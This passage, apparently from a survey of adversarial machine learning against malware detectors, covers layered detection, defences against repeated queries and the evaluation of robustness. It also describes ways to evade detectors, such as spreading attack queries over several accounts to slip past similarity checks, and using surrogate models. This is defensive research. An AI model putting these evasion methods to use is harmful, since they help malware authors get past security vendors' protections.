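In the standard version, every file that the first two layers don't flag goes through the emulator. This version was the most robust in almost every test, but it needed at least four seconds per file on average, because harmless programs pass through every layer. A faster version skips the emulator when the decision trees are confident that a file is harmless. The version that was fastest to train still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

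Skipping the emulator also helps attackers, because malware that the trees rate as harmless enough never reaches the last layer. In the fastest-to-train version, the last layer stopped almost none of the attacks that did reach it. It had trained on only 3,373 behaviour records instead of 67,611.

An attacker could also slow the detector by sending it many files that evade the first two layers, even if the last layer catches them all. Each of these files goes to the emulator, which takes about eight seconds to process it.

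Ponte and colleagues took attacks designed to fool the signatures, the trees or a stand-in for the trees, and tested them on the full system. They didn't try to disguise the programs' behaviour or pack any malware specially for the test, so they treat their robustness figures as optimistic.

### Spotting repeated queries

A vendor that runs its detector on a server can watch for users who submit many versions of a file to find one that gets through. It stores a short fingerprint of each submitted file and compares it with those of recent submissions. Dozens of near-identical files from one user suggest such a search. The vendor can then block the user, delay its responses or send the files to an analyst.

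Checking for similar submissions works best against attacks that need hundreds of queries per file. REPLICANT needs far fewer, so the vendor would have to react after only a few similar submissions to stop it. A software developer who scans several versions of a new program produces the same pattern. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. If the vendor allows three similar files per account, seven accounts are enough for 20 queries.

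Even a perfect check can't detect an attack prepared entirely on a surrogate or, as in the Cylance case, on a private copy of the detector. Keeping part of the detector secret, such as the scrambling key in Magika or a random choice between models, makes surrogates less accurate. These defences fail if the secret leaks or the models share a weakness.

### Why defences fail against new attacks

Researchers often test a defence with the attack that inspired it. That attack may fail only because the defence has removed the weakness it exploits, so the test can make a classifier look more secure than it is. When McFadden and colleagues hardened a random forest with the transplantation attack, that attack's success rate fell to 8%, but REPLICANT, which uses the same code fragments in different combinations, still succeeded 77% of the time.

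A defence can also fail because it blocks only some ways of evading the classifier. Herzog and colleagues removed the negative weights from only the last layer of a neural network. Its F1 score fell from 0.38 to 0.18, but the strongest attack still evaded it 100% of the time. Added features could still lower the values that earlier layers passed on. Gradient masking can also make a defence look stronger than it is.

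A sound evaluation therefore needs an *adaptive* attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs an attack for it. For MalSets, the researchers adapted the transplantation attack to calculate exactly how much each code fragment would change the score. The adapted attack failed, which is much stronger evidence for the defence than the failure of an attack designed for another model.

If the attacker uses a trained agent, the evaluator should retrain it against the finished defence. Against the hardened Android detectors, agents with a fixed strategy succeeded 0.1% of the time, while agents trained on those detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. The two tests covered somewhat different periods, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. The evaluator should also give the attacker more computing time and more kinds of edit than the defender used in training.

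The attack success rate can be misleading even when the attack is strong. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and an attack hides 300 of those 900, a success rate of 33%. Detector B catches only the 300 most obvious files and the attack hides 30 of them, a success rate of 10%. Under attack, A still detects 600 files and B detects 270, even though B's lower attack success rate makes it appear more robust.

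Li and colleagues made their comparison fairer by setting all nine models to the same false positive rate and attacking only malware that every model had detected. This prevents a model from looking robust because it was tested on easier files, but it excludes malware that the weaker models missed. The MalGuise attack had its lowest success rate, 3%, against a model that detected only 31% of malware before any attack. Multiplying the detection rate by the share of attacks that failed suggests this model would detect about 30% of malware under attack, compared with 61% for the undefended model. The estimate is rough because the attack success rates come from the easiest malware to detect, but the gap is large enough that a vendor would probably be better off with no defence than with this one.
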